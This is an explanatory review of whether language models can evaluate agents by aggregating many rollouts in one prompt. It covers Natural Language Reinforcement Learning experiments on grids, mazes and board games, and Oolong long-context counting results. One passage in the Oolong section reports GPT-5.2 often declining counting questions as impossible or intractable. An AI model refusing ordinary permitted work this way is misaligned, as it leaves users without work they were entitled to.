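# Using large language models as training-free evaluators through in-context aggregation

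## What does it mean to evaluate by aggregating examples in context?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. People use these models to write and answer questions, and increasingly to evaluate things, such as by grading an essay, picking the better of two answers, or estimating how well another AI system performs. One way to do this, called in-context aggregation, is to put many examples into a single prompt, such as several recorded attempts at the same task, and ask for one overall evaluation. The method is training-free if nobody adjusts the model's internal parameters (its weights) for this purpose.

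Evaluating by aggregating examples in context has become important in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and adjusting to how well it did. This requires constant evaluation, traditionally done by averaging numbers. Some recent methods instead prompt a model to read several attempts and write a summary. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well models aggregate the attempts.

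### Agents, rollouts and value

In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. It might search the web, run code or talk to a customer. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs. At each step, the agent either writes to the customer or makes a call to the shop's database. It scores 1 if the database ends up with the right entries and the agent has broken none of the shop's rules.

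The agent's policy is how it chooses actions. For a language model, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) defines the policy as a probability distribution over the next action or token (a word or piece of a word), given the context so far. Because the policy is a distribution, the same agent can succeed at a job on one attempt and fail at it on another.

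A rollout is one complete recorded attempt at a task, and several rollouts of the same task form a group. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls the attempt a "trial" and its record a "transcript", and many papers use "trajectory". The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database, which a reader with only the transcript has to infer.

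The return of a rollout is the total reward it earns:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. In many agent tasks the only reward comes at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting the return is 1 or 0.

Value is the expected return from a given situation $s$ if a given policy $\pi$ carries on from there:

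$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid s, \pi\,\right]$$

With returns of 1 or 0, value is just the probability of success. Nobody can observe it directly. The standard remedy is to start $K$ rollouts from the same situation and take the mean of their returns:

$$\hat{V}^{\pi}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} G_k$$

This is the Monte Carlo estimate. It is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the whole procedure it averages out to the true value. In *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a language model perform this operation.

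### Eight rollouts, as a number and as a paragraph

Suppose an agent attempts one τ-bench job eight times and succeeds five times. (Eight is a realistic group size. When Hong and colleagues run GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, it averages the reward over eight rollouts.) The estimated value at the start of the job is 5/8 = 0.625, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{8}} \approx 0.17$$

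That estimate is rough. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 0.28 to 0.97, and an agent that truly succeeds half the time will get five or more successes in 36% of groups of eight rollouts. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. Still, anyone can calculate it from the number of successes and the number of rollouts.

A language model could also read the same eight rollouts and write a paragraph about them, which could mostly add reasons why they succeeded or failed. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the shop's rules allow only one modification to an order, and the agent makes it before checking whether the customer wants anything else changed. If two of our three failures happened this way, a good paragraph would include this, and its reader would know to ask the customer first. The number 0.625 contains no such information. Feng and colleagues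 object to the Monte Carlo average because it discards every concrete state and action in the rollouts.

What the paragraph could lose is the proportion. "The agent usually completes the exchange but sometimes modifies the order too early" is a fair description of five successes in eight. It is equally fair for seven in eight, or for 500 in 800, where the standard error would be a tenth of the size. If two policies have values of 0.6 and 0.7, the difference between them can vanish inside the word "usually". This does happen in practice. Feng and colleagues print examples from tic-tac-toe in which the prompt asks for a win probability and the model answers that it is "high" or "extremely high". (The sample answer in the prompt was also in words, so the model may just have copied the format.)

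A prompt can ask for the count as well as the reasons, but then someone has to check whether the count is right.

### Fitting the examples into a prompt

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the overview page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1 million tokens. Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 1 million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

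Agent rollouts can be so long that several won't fit in one context window. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, worked with search and research agents whose rollouts averaged between 12,000 and 72,000 tokens, depending on the model and the task. Eight rollouts at the 72,000-token average total about 576,000 tokens, which would fit in a million-token window but not in the 128,000-token window used in these experiments.

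Two common workarounds are to keep only the final answer from each rollout, or to have a model summarise each rollout and then combine the summaries. Both discard material, and how much this hurts seems to depend on the task. Lee and colleagues tried both with eight rollouts from GLM-4.7-Flash. On BrowseComp, a test of hard factual web searches, combining summaries got 55.3% right and combining final answers got 53.3%, but this gap is only three questions out of 150, which is weak evidence of a difference. On HealthBench-Hard, which grades long medical answers against a rubric, combining summaries scored 7.4 and combining final answers scored 15.7. The average single attempt scored 8.7, so combining summaries was slightly worse than not aggregating. Lee and colleagues attribute this to compression, which removes detail that a long answer needs.

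### Learning from examples, judging and aggregating

Models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. An example that comes with its score, outcome or verdict is called a labelled example, or "shot". *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes applying this to evaluation, with a prompt that shows pairs of answers and the correct verdict on each pair, followed by a new pair for the model to judge. Aggregation over rollouts relies on the same ability to use what is in the prompt, but the model evaluates the examples themselves instead of using them as a guide to a new case.

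A judge is a model that assesses a finished output or rollout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts for the common formats. A pointwise judge rates one response, for example from 1 to 10, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two. Either can use a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a listwise format, in which the judge receives a set of candidates together. This is close to in-context aggregation, but a listwise judge typically ranks or scores the candidates individually, while an aggregator gives one answer for the whole set.

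A critic estimates the value of an unfinished situation or a single action by judging its likely outcome. In this role, a prompted aggregator most directly replaces the Monte Carlo mean. "Evaluator" covers all of these roles.

### What goes in and what comes out

"Can language models evaluate by aggregating examples?" is really a bundle of questions, because both the examples and the evaluation come in different kinds. The examples may be rollouts with known outcomes, rollouts without them, or outputs with scores attached. The evaluation may be a statistic, a verdict or a written assessment. Here is one task for each combination, using the customer-service agent:

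| Examples in the prompt | Statistic | Verdict | Written assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with known outcomes | What share of the eight succeeded? | Is this agent good enough to deploy? | Why did three attempts fail? |
| Rollouts without outcomes | How many probably succeeded? | Which attempt is best? | Where do the attempts diverge, and which course looks right? |
| Outputs with scores attached | What score should a new reply get? | Does the new reply pass? | What do the high-scoring replies have in common? |

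Evidence about one cell doesn't carry over to another. In the left-hand column, for example, a model could count perfectly and still estimate the success rate poorly on rollouts without outcomes. If every rollout ends with its reward, the model only has to read and count the rewards. If the outcomes are missing, it has to judge each rollout before counting, and its mistakes affect the total. If it misjudges one rollout in five, among successes and failures alike, a true success rate of 0.625 comes out at 0.575 on average, and a true rate of 0.9 at 0.74. More rollouts will not fix this, because the error is a bias rather than noise.

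Even a request for a statistic can be ambiguous. When asked how reliable an agent is, a model could reasonably report either of two measures that Anthropic's guide distinguishes: pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.625 and three attempts, pass@k is about 0.95 and pass^k is about 0.24.

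Some research on aggregation falls outside the table. Lee and colleagues test aggregators that read several rollouts and then write a new answer to the original task. This is useful, but it isn't evaluation, and a model could do it very well while misreporting how often the agent succeeded.

### The claim to test

Hong and colleagues give one reason to leave the aggregator untrained. Their method includes a "language evaluator", a prompted model that receives a situation, an action and several short descriptions of possible futures, and writes a critique of the action. They note that this amounts to aggregating and summarising the descriptions in context, something models "have demonstrated a priori efficacy in without additional training", citing Feng and colleagues. They conclude that, for evaluation, only the part of the system that predicts the futures needs training.

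The claim covers only descriptions of rollouts, each a few sentences long. Hong and colleagues themselves think that aggregating whole rollouts in context scales badly as rollouts get longer.

There is little evidence, though, that a language model can evaluate by aggregating examples in context. Feng and colleagues prompt a model to turn several rollouts into a language value, a written assessment that replaces the numerical one. But to support the model's ability to do this, they cite a news summarisation benchmark and a survey of information extraction, and neither task involves weighing repeated attempts at a task against each other. Their agents did improve, but that is evidence about the whole system, and the quality of the summaries is only one part of it. The experiments in *Natural Language Actor-Critic* don't settle the question either, because they gave the evaluator only one predicted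 future each time.

"Efficacy" at summarising could mean any of the following:

- **The summary is readable.** It is fluent, on topic and in the right format.
- **The summary is faithful.** What it reports about the examples is true, including how many went which way.
- **The summary supports good evaluation.** Judgements that rest on it are accurate: they predict success, or at least put the better action ahead of the worse one.

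A readable summary can still be unfaithful. Feng and colleagues print one from a maze game in which the goal is at position (8, 6). In the summary, one look-ahead reaches (6, 6), one step from the goal, and a few lines later another reaches (6, 6), two steps from the goal. They present the summary as an example of a more balanced and informed assessment, and it reads like one. This shows how easy such a contradiction is to miss, although the model was GPT-4o mini, from 2024, so the example doesn't indicate what current models get wrong.

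Even a perfectly faithful summary of eight examples will mislead if the examples are unrepresentative, just as their mean would. A summary that gets the count wrong may still favour the right action, which is often all a training algorithm needs. An agent's improvement with the help of such summaries is therefore weak evidence that the summaries are accurate.

Someone can check faithfulness by counting the successes in the prompt and comparing the result with the model's estimate, but checking the evaluation requires evidence from outside the prompt. For example, 400 fresh rollouts from the same situation would estimate a value near 0.625 to within about 0.05.

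## How can a language model stand in for an average over rollouts?

The idea that a prompted model can replace an average comes largely from *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*. In the first version, from February 2024, Feng and colleagues rewrote the basic equations of reinforcement learning, replacing numbers with text, and tested them on small grid worlds. They presented a later version, with experiments on mazes and board games, at an ICLR 2025 workshop. The aggregator is an untrained model in every experiment, so any evidence that untrained aggregation works should appear in these results.

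### The Bellman equation

Estimating a value doesn't require following every rollout to its end, because the value of a situation depends on the values of the situations that can come next. The Bellman equation expresses this:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a,\,s'}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy picks, $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The expectation averages over everything that can happen in one step.

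Suppose the customer-service agent begins half of its attempts by asking whether the customer wants anything else changed, and succeeds on 80% of those. In the other half, it modifies the order right away and succeeds on 45%. With no reward for the first step itself and no discounting, the value at the start is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.625.

The temporal-difference (TD) estimate applies the equation to samples. It takes $K$ single steps from $s$, looks up the current estimate for each situation they lead to, and averages:

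$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\, r_k + \gamma \hat{V}(s'_k) \,\right]$$

This is usually less noisy than the Monte Carlo estimate because only the next step varies, but it is biased whenever the estimates it relies on are wrong. With exact arithmetic, applying the full Bellman equation to every situation at once multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, the estimates converge to the true values over repeated rounds from any starting point.

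### Replacing the arithmetic with prompts

Feng and colleagues keep the structure of the equation and swap out its operations:

$$V^{L}_{\pi}(s) = \underset{a,\,s'}{G_1}\Big(\, G_2\big(\, d(a, r, s'),\; V^{L}_{\pi}(s') \,\big)\Big)$$

$V^{L}_{\pi}$ is the language value, and $d$ describes one step in words, including the action, the reward and the new situation. $G_1$ and $G_2$ are prompted models. $G_2$ replaces the plus sign by merging the description of a step with the evaluation of the situation that step led to. Because paragraphs can't be averaged arithmetically, $G_1$ replaces the expectation by reading several of these merged texts and writing one evaluation.

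A language Monte Carlo estimate works like this:

1. Start $K$ rollouts from the situation and let each run to its end.
2. Put the written records of all $K$ into one prompt.
3. Have $G_1$ write an evaluation of the starting situation.

A language TD estimate looks only a little way ahead:

1. Take $K$ short look-aheads from the situation. (The equation has one step, but some experiments use several.)
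2. Describe each look-ahead in words.
3. Have a model evaluate the situation in which each one ends.
4. Have $G_2$ merge each description with its evaluation.
5. Have $G_1$ combine the $K$ results.

To choose an action, another prompted model reads the evaluations of the candidate actions and picks one. This only works if the evaluations are comparable. Hong and colleagues, whose critic also writes its evaluations, assume that the critiques of all possible actions form a single order, from the most negative in sentiment to the most positive.

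Feng and colleagues say that their equations are analogies, not derivations, and they put "bias" and "variance" in quotation marks when they apply the words to text. The analogy seems weakest for variance. If rollouts differ widely, their mean is noisy, and adding more rollouts reduces the noise. With a prompted aggregator, Feng and colleagues expect the variety itself to cause trouble, because the model has to find what matters among diverse records. More rollouts give it more records to search. There is also no counterpart to the mean's shrinking error. Feng and colleagues leave the theory to future work, so repeated rounds of $G_1$ and $G_2$ are not guaranteed to converge.

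### A grid with a known answer

In the first experiment, which is simple enough to check by hand, an agent moves up, down, left or right at random on a 4 × 4 grid. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the walk ends at either of two opposite corners. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 evaluate this random policy over four rounds of the language Bellman equation. They labeled the squares with letters so that the model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of coordinates.

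The square labelled g is in a corner, three moves from either exit. Solving the ordinary Bellman equation gives it a value of −22, meaning that an agent moving at random needs 22 moves on average to get out. GPT-4's evaluation after three rounds instead describes the shortest routes and gives them a value of −2. The correct value for the shortest routes is −3, but the bigger problem is that the aggregator has replaced an average over random moves with the best available move.

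Feng and colleagues noticed this and count it in the method's favour. They prompted GPT-4 to evaluate the policy, and it improved the policy instead, reaching the right action for every square by the last round. Four rounds is not much faster than the conventional method on this grid, though they think it is, because three rounds of ordinary arithmetic on the random policy, starting from zero, already show the best move from every square. The values themselves take much longer to settle.

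Best-case reasoning is riskier when the result of a move is uncertain. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses slippery ice to reach a goal and may slide in a direction it didn't choose. The prompts from the plain grid failed here, and Feng and colleagues think the large number of variations distracted the model. They got it working by giving GPT-4 headings to fill in: important squares, immediate risks, future risks, safest path and final evaluation. Their printed answer for square (2, 0) lists moving down both as an immediate risk, because it leads into a hole, and as the first step of the safest path. Either outcome is possible on slippery ice. An average would weight each by how often it happens, but the answer contains no frequencies.

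Four rounds of evaluating and improving the policy raised its average value from 0.062 to 0.327, which is 59% of the best possible policy's 0.555. Along the way, the value fell from 0.326 to 0.261. This could not happen with exact evaluation, because choosing the highest-valued action in every situation never makes a policy worse. Unless the drop is measurement noise, some of the evaluations were wrong or the model used them badly when choosing actions. Feng and colleagues attribute the shortfall to hallucinations, which carry over from each round to the next.

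### One decision in a maze

The next experiments use GPT-4o mini in every role and mazes from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a collection of test environments for language-model agents. The agent receives a text description of its position, the goal's position, its past moves and any adjacent walls. To evaluate an action, the program tries it, follows it with random moves, and repeats this $K$ times. GPT-4o mini evaluates the final position of each look-ahead and then aggregates the evaluations.

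In an appendix, Feng and colleagues print the prompts and answers for an agent at (5, 7), with the goal at (8, 6) and walls directly above and below the agent. (Coordinates are row and column, with rows numbered downwards.) The evaluations of single positions look reasonable. For an agent that has moved to (5, 9), the model correctly calculates the distance to the goal, ignoring walls, as 3 + 3 = 6, and rates the position as not ideal.

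The aggregation prompt contains the agent's history, the action under evaluation (moving down), and the look-aheads with their evaluations. Its instructions are to summarise the look-aheads and then judge concisely how good the action is. (The appendix labels this prompt $G_2$, although combining several look-aheads is $G_1$'s job in the equations.) The answer contains at least three errors:

- It judges moving up instead of moving down.
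- It gives the distance to the goal as 6. It has just placed the goal three rows down and one column to the left, which makes 4. Since 6 is the right distance from (5, 9), the model may have carried the number over from a look-ahead.
- It lists up and right as the blocked directions, when the walls are above and below.

The mix-up between actions could be a slip in preparing the appendix, but the other two errors are there whichever action the answer is about. The answer is still right that the move is ineffective because the agent would stay where it is, which is true of both up and down.

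The summary with the contradiction about (6, 6), described in the previous section, also evaluates moving down from this square. It includes the fact that the wall blocks the move, but still rates the move favourably because some of the random moves afterwards came near the goal. It also includes the claim that the agent can reach the goal in two more steps if it navigates correctly. Neither moving up nor moving down has any effect here, so an accurate evaluator would rate them equally. Some of the difference in ratings could be due to luck in the random look-aheads, but the rating is again based on a best case, whereas the equation uses an average.

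The look-ahead did correct one important mistake. Without it, the model overlooked the wall and wrote that moving down leads to (6, 7). With it, the model could read in the prompt that the agent hadn't moved.

### Results in the mazes

Feng and colleagues tested each method from 30 starting positions with 3 random seeds. Runs in *LMRL Gym* stop after at most 100 moves. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the one that reaches the goal, which gives 0, so an average reward of −11 corresponds to about 12 moves.

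| Method (GPT-4o mini throughout) | "Double T" maze | "Medium" maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy, no evaluation | −27.29 ± 4.43 | −27.05 ± 5.27 |
| Evaluation without look-ahead | −18.33 ± 6.11 | −33.57 ± 14.41 |
| 1 look-ahead of 3 steps | −17.85 ± 3.68 | −20.85 ± 7.59 |
| 4 look-aheads of 1 step | −17.48 ± 4.53 | −12.65 ± 4.72 |
| 4 look-aheads of 3 steps | −12.74 ± 4.47 | −15.09 ± 4.44 |
| 6 look-aheads of 3 steps | −12.15 ± 2.96 | −15.44 ± 4.97 |
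| 8 look-aheads of 3 steps | −11.19 ± 2.86 | −12.23 ± 4.49 |

With eight look-aheads the agent needs fewer than half as many moves as the plain policy in both mazes. This is a big effect, and no weights changed. Evaluating actions without look-ahead is much less dependable: it helped in one maze and seems to have hurt in the other, though with an error range of ±14 it's hard to be sure. (Feng and colleagues don't specify whether the ± figures are standard deviations or standard errors. One run that never reaches the goal costs 100, so a few failures could account for a lot of the spread.)

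Comparing one look-ahead with four of the same length tests aggregation most directly, because a single look-ahead leaves nothing to combine. Using four instead of one reduces the number of moves by about 5 in the double T maze and 6 in the medium maze. Using eight instead of four reduces it by another 1.5 and 3, respectively, which is well within the error ranges. The medium maze also shows no steady trend, since six look-aheads did slightly worse than four, and four single-step look-aheads did about as well as eight three-step ones.

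Even the step from one look-ahead to four mixes the effect of the model's aggregation with the effect of having more information about the maze, which should help any sensible method. With eight look-aheads, the program makes up to 96 trial moves before each real one (four actions, eight look-aheads, three steps), while the plain policy makes none. A few lines of code could use the same look-aheads, for example by averaging the final distances to the goal or by choosing the action whose best look-ahead came closest, but Feng and colleagues include no such baseline. The results therefore show that looking ahead helps GPT-4o mini, but not how much its skill at aggregating contributes.

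A best-case reading may be an advantage here. The look-aheads consist of random moves, but the agent doesn't have to move randomly afterwards, so one look-ahead that finds a way through deserves more weight than an average would give it. A best-case reading would do harm in the customer-service example, where an evaluation based on what the agent can do will overstate how often the agent does it.

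### Training a model on the aggregator's evaluations

In the board games, the aggregator's evaluations become training data for a smaller model. Breakthrough is a game in which a player wins by getting a pawn to the opponent's home row. Feng and colleagues chose a 5 × 5 version that language models know little about. The prompted aggregator is LLaMA-3.1-70B, and the model in training, the value function, is LLaMA-3.1-8B. First, Monte Carlo tree search, a conventional game-playing algorithm, plays a few moves ahead from each position in a large collection. Then the following steps repeat:

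1. The 8B model evaluates the positions where the look-aheads end.
2. The 70B model aggregates these into an evaluation of the position where they started.
3. The 8B model trains to reproduce that evaluation.

In the test, a model has to say which side is ahead in a position. Feng and colleagues determined the correct answers by playing each position to the end many times, and kept only positions where one side won clearly more often. GPT-4o and the two LLaMA models, prompted without this training, were right at most 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and more than 85% for the trained model.

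This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the aggregator passes on accurate information. The labels come from played-out games and don't depend on any language model's evaluations, and the small model did much better than the 70B model whose evaluations it learned from. The information probably enters when a look-ahead reaches the end of a game and the prompt shows who won. Later rounds can then carry it back to earlier positions, as TD estimation is meant to do.

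This evidence is fairly coarse, though. The task is only to pick which of two sides is ahead, and the test leaves out close positions. The prompted models also seem to have judged the board without the look-aheads, so the 61% and 85% figures don't compare the aggregator with the trained model. Feng and colleagues don't report the most relevant number, which is the accuracy of the 70B model's own evaluations when its prompt includes the look-aheads.

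In one printed example, the aggregated evaluation contains errors that don't affect that score. White is to move and has eight pawns to Black's six. White loses two pawns and captures nothing in one look-ahead, and wins a pawn in the other. The aggregator writes that both show a clear path to victory for White, a sentence it took almost word for word from the evaluation of the second look-ahead's final position. It then recommends moving a pawn from d3 to d4, which is illegal because a black pawn is on d4 and pawns can't capture straight ahead. The move would have been legal at the end of the second look-ahead, after the black pawn had left. The accuracy test counts only the verdict that White is ahead, but the small model trains on the whole text, including the illegal move.

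More look-ahead wasn't always better in Breakthrough either. Looking ahead eight steps gave higher accuracy than four on positions from the training set but slightly lower accuracy on new ones, which Feng and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting.

### Tic-tac-toe, and FrozenLake again

The tic-tac-toe experiment uses language Monte Carlo. For each position and move, the prompted 70B model reads $K$ complete games, each ending with a statement of who won, and writes an evaluation. It also uses such evaluations to pick improved moves. The experiment trains two copies of the 8B model, one as the policy and one as the value function. Against an opponent that plays at random, the policy's win rate rose from about 0.4 to 0.9. This beat prompted GPT-4o and the same 8B model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

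Feng and colleagues first compared 1, 2 and 5 games per move, and in a later version 1, 5 and 10. More games made training steadier in both comparisons, although the only evidence given is learning curves. An aggregator that behaved like an average would produce this pattern, but so would one that went with the majority, or one that reacted to any loss, since extra games make a rare loss more likely to turn up.

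The printed example doesn't help to tell these apart. All five of its games are identical. O plays the winning square at once, and the model scores the move 1. The model scores another move 0.9 based on a single game, which O also wins. The lower score could be sensible caution about a sample of one, or an echo of the −0.9 in the prompt's sample answer. A table of settings in the appendix describes value aggregation in this experiment as an average over returns, but the prompts contain only records of games, so it's unclear where such an average would be taken.

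Feng and colleagues later moved this set-up to FrozenLake with few changes, and it did better there than RAGEN, another system for training language-model agents by reinforcement learning. However, the prompt tells the model to score a move by the remaining distance to the goal, with −5 for falling into a hole and 5 for arriving. In the sample answer, the only rollout ends in a hole, yet the move counts as favourable and scores −0.3 because it took the player one square closer. A model that follows this example measures distance rather than estimating an expected return. Telling the model that distance matters is also a useful hint, which might explain part of the improvement.

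### How far the inference goes

The aggregator itself never received any training, but only the earlier experiments did without training altogether:

| Experiment | Prompted only | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid, first FrozenLake test | GPT-4 as evaluator, aggregator and policy improver | Nothing |
| Mazes | GPT-4o mini in every role | Nothing |
| Breakthrough | LLaMA-3.1-70B as aggregator | LLaMA-3.1-8B as value function |
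| Tic-tac-toe, second FrozenLake test | LLaMA-3.1-70B as aggregator and chooser of improved moves | Two LLaMA-3.1-8B models, as policy and value function |

Hong and colleagues are partly right in what they infer from this work, since a system can improve even with an untrained aggregator. But improvement doesn't rule out errors in the aggregator's answers, and the printed ones miscount distances, misplace walls and report best cases. Some of the improvement also depends on other safeguards. In tic-tac-toe, the trained value function hallucinated about moves it hadn't seen, so Feng and colleagues limited the choice to moves the agent was already likely to make. They also mixed in data from earlier rounds to keep the model from forgetting.

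In the first version, Feng and colleagues acknowledged that they measured their language values only by how well the resulting policy performed, and wrote that they were working on a better metric. The Breakthrough test is a step toward one, but it measures the trained model. Two further experiments would test the aggregator directly. The first would replace $G_1$ with a numerical mean while keeping the rollouts and the rest of the system fixed. The second would ask $G_1$ for the share of games won and compare its answer with the count. This would take almost no extra work in tic-tac-toe, where every record already ends with the winner.

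The limitations appendix of the latest version also states that the experiments cover only discrete actions and situations that are easy to put into text, and that they are small because calling large models so often is expensive. It describes the method as much slower than conventional reinforcement learning with small networks and still lacking a theory beyond analogy. The first version listed hallucination as a severe problem, but the later appendix doesn't mention it or the accuracy of the aggregator.

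The small scale matters for applying the result to agents. A game of tic-tac-toe has at most nine moves, so these experiments can't settle the doubt Hong and colleagues raise about long rollouts.

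## Can models count and summarise accurately over many examples in one prompt?

Researchers have compared models' counts over long prompts with the true counts, though on simpler material than rollouts. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built *OOLONG*, a benchmark of counting and comparing over long lists, and have since extended it to newer models. Other researchers have checked whether summaries of film reviews, medical trials and public opinion keep the balance of their sources.

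### A long list of easy items

Each prompt in the main part of Oolong is a long list of short texts, each with a user ID and a date. The texts come from ten existing classification datasets. They include text messages labelled as spam or not spam, news stories labelled with one of four topics, and app reviews labelled as positive or negative. The model doesn't see these labels, so it has to work them out and then answer a question about the whole list.

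Bertsch and colleagues wanted the individual texts to be easy to label, so that a low score would reflect trouble handling many texts together. They had two fairly modest models label each text individually and removed any that both got wrong, at most 0.635% of a dataset. They also drew the mix of labels in each prompt at random, so a model couldn't rely on what it knows about how common spam usually is.

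The simplest questions are only about the labels, such as which label is most common or how many messages are spam. Others also involve users (which of two users sent more spam?) or dates (was spam more common before or after a certain day?). Prompts range from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. A text message with its user and date averages 57 tokens, so an 8,000-token prompt holds about 130 messages and a 128,000-token prompt holds about 2,100.

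Answers that are a label, a user, a date or a comparison have to match exactly. Numbers earn partial credit, where $y$ is the true count and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer:

$$\text{score} = 0.75^{\,|y-\hat{y}|}$$

Oolong's scoring is too strict for long lists and too lenient for short ones when the purpose is evaluation, because it depends only on the absolute error in a count. A count that is off by 1 scores 0.75, off by 3 scores 0.42, and off by 10 scores 0.06. If 1,050 of 2,100 messages are spam and a model answers 1,060, it scores 0.06, although its proportion is wrong by only half a percentage point, which is more precise than anyone needs when evaluating an agent. If a model reports four successes in eight rollouts when there were five, it scores 0.75, although its proportion is wrong by 12.5 points.

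### Scores at different lengths

Here are the scores of five of the models, in percent, by prompt length in tokens:

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

Bertsch and colleagues report scores for fifteen models at 128,000 tokens, and fourteen scored below 50%. The prompts fit comfortably within nearly all of these models' context windows, so the models are not missing part of the list.

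Strict scoring of counts probably explains some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it. Models did worst on the questions about time, many of which ask for a date or a comparison rather than a large number.

### Giving the model the labels

A wrong count could come from misreading individual texts or from losing track of them. To separate these causes, Bertsch and colleagues gave four models a version of the test with the correct label printed beside every text. For most questions, the model only had to find the relevant lines and count them. Scores rose by just 0.79 to 10.9 points, depending on the model.

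Bertsch and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly to find and aggregate the items, and two results support this. The labels didn't consistently help more on longer prompts. They should have if misread texts were the main problem, because mistakes would accumulate as the list grew. The labels also helped GPT-5 nano no more than GPT-5, although the smaller, weaker model should misread more texts.

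This bears directly on rollouts with known outcomes: on long lists, having the outcomes seems to remove only a small part of the difficulty.

The scoring may understate the benefit, however. If the labels reduced a model's error on a long list from 50 to 10, its score on that question would only rise from 0 to 0.06. The gains were also small partly because Bertsch and colleagues made sure the texts were easy to classify. Supplying the labels could help much more when single items are hard to classify.

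### Models that don't answer

Some of the low scores come from models that gave no answer at all. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and very good at finding items in long prompts, yet it did worse on Oolong because it often declined, describing the task as impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens the two compare like this:

| | Questions attempted | Correct when attempted | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
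| GPT-5 | 83% | 44.5% | about 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 52.8% | about 17% |

GPT-5.2 was more accurate on the questions it attempted, but it may have declined the harder ones, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it counts better. A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong count, so whoever runs the evaluation can try something else.

Other models reached their maximum output length while still writing out their reasoning, before they gave an answer. With prompts of 256,000 tokens, this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 64% of questions and to Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore have scored at most 55% at this length, even if it counted perfectly. With prompts of 512,000 tokens, it reached the limit on only 11.8% of questions, and Bertsch and colleagues don't know why.

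DeepSeek-R1 tends to label every text one by one before working out which ones matter, and 56% of a sample of 2,400 of its responses contained no final answer. In one example, it breaks off in the middle of the twentieth of 21 sentence pairs. That is a short list, so R1's scores may reflect a tight output limit more than an inability to count.

More reasoning doesn't always help either. Bertsch and colleagues compared the high and low reasoning settings of GPT-5 nano and found that the high setting helped on short prompts but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. They suspect that the model labels every item when it has the space and otherwise uses a rougher method.

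### Newer models

Models released in 2026 do better, but their accuracy still falls as the prompt gets longer. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) generated fresh Oolong questions and gave GPT-5.4 the entire list of examples in one prompt. Its score fell from 0.72 at 10,000 tokens to 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.48 at 320,000. Random guessing would have scored 0.23 at the shortest length and 0.16 at the longest. With only 30 questions at each length, any single score could easily be off by 0.08 or 0.09, but the downward trend holds across nearly all six lengths.

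Sandlund also ran GPT-5.4 on RULER, an older long-context benchmark (unrelated to a rollout-scoring method with the same name). Eight of RULER's 13 tasks ask the model to find items planted in a long text. GPT-5.4 scored about 0.95 at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens. A model's ability to find things in a long prompt is therefore poor evidence that it can count them.

*LONGHARNESS BENCH* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.6-sol scored 64% on 50 Oolong questions when it read the prompt directly, and 70% to 86% with software that let it work through the text in parts. These scores are well above GPT-5's 46%, though with 50 questions the standard error is about 7 points. Neither paper covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The results suggest that models improved considerably at this task in a year, but were still unreliable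 when reading the prompt directly.

Some of the remaining mistakes don't recur every time the same question is asked. *TrajLong* (2026), using a different protocol, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 78% on Oolong over three attempts per question, but 91% when only the best attempt counts. Asking a question several times would therefore expose some mistakes, because the answers would disagree, but it wouldn't show which answer is right.

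### Counting events in a conversation

The short texts in these lists are independent of each other, unlike the steps of a rollout. The second part of Oolong is more like a rollout. It uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the model has to answer questions such as how often a character rolled or which spell was most common. An episode averages 55,000 tokens, about the length of a long agent rollout.

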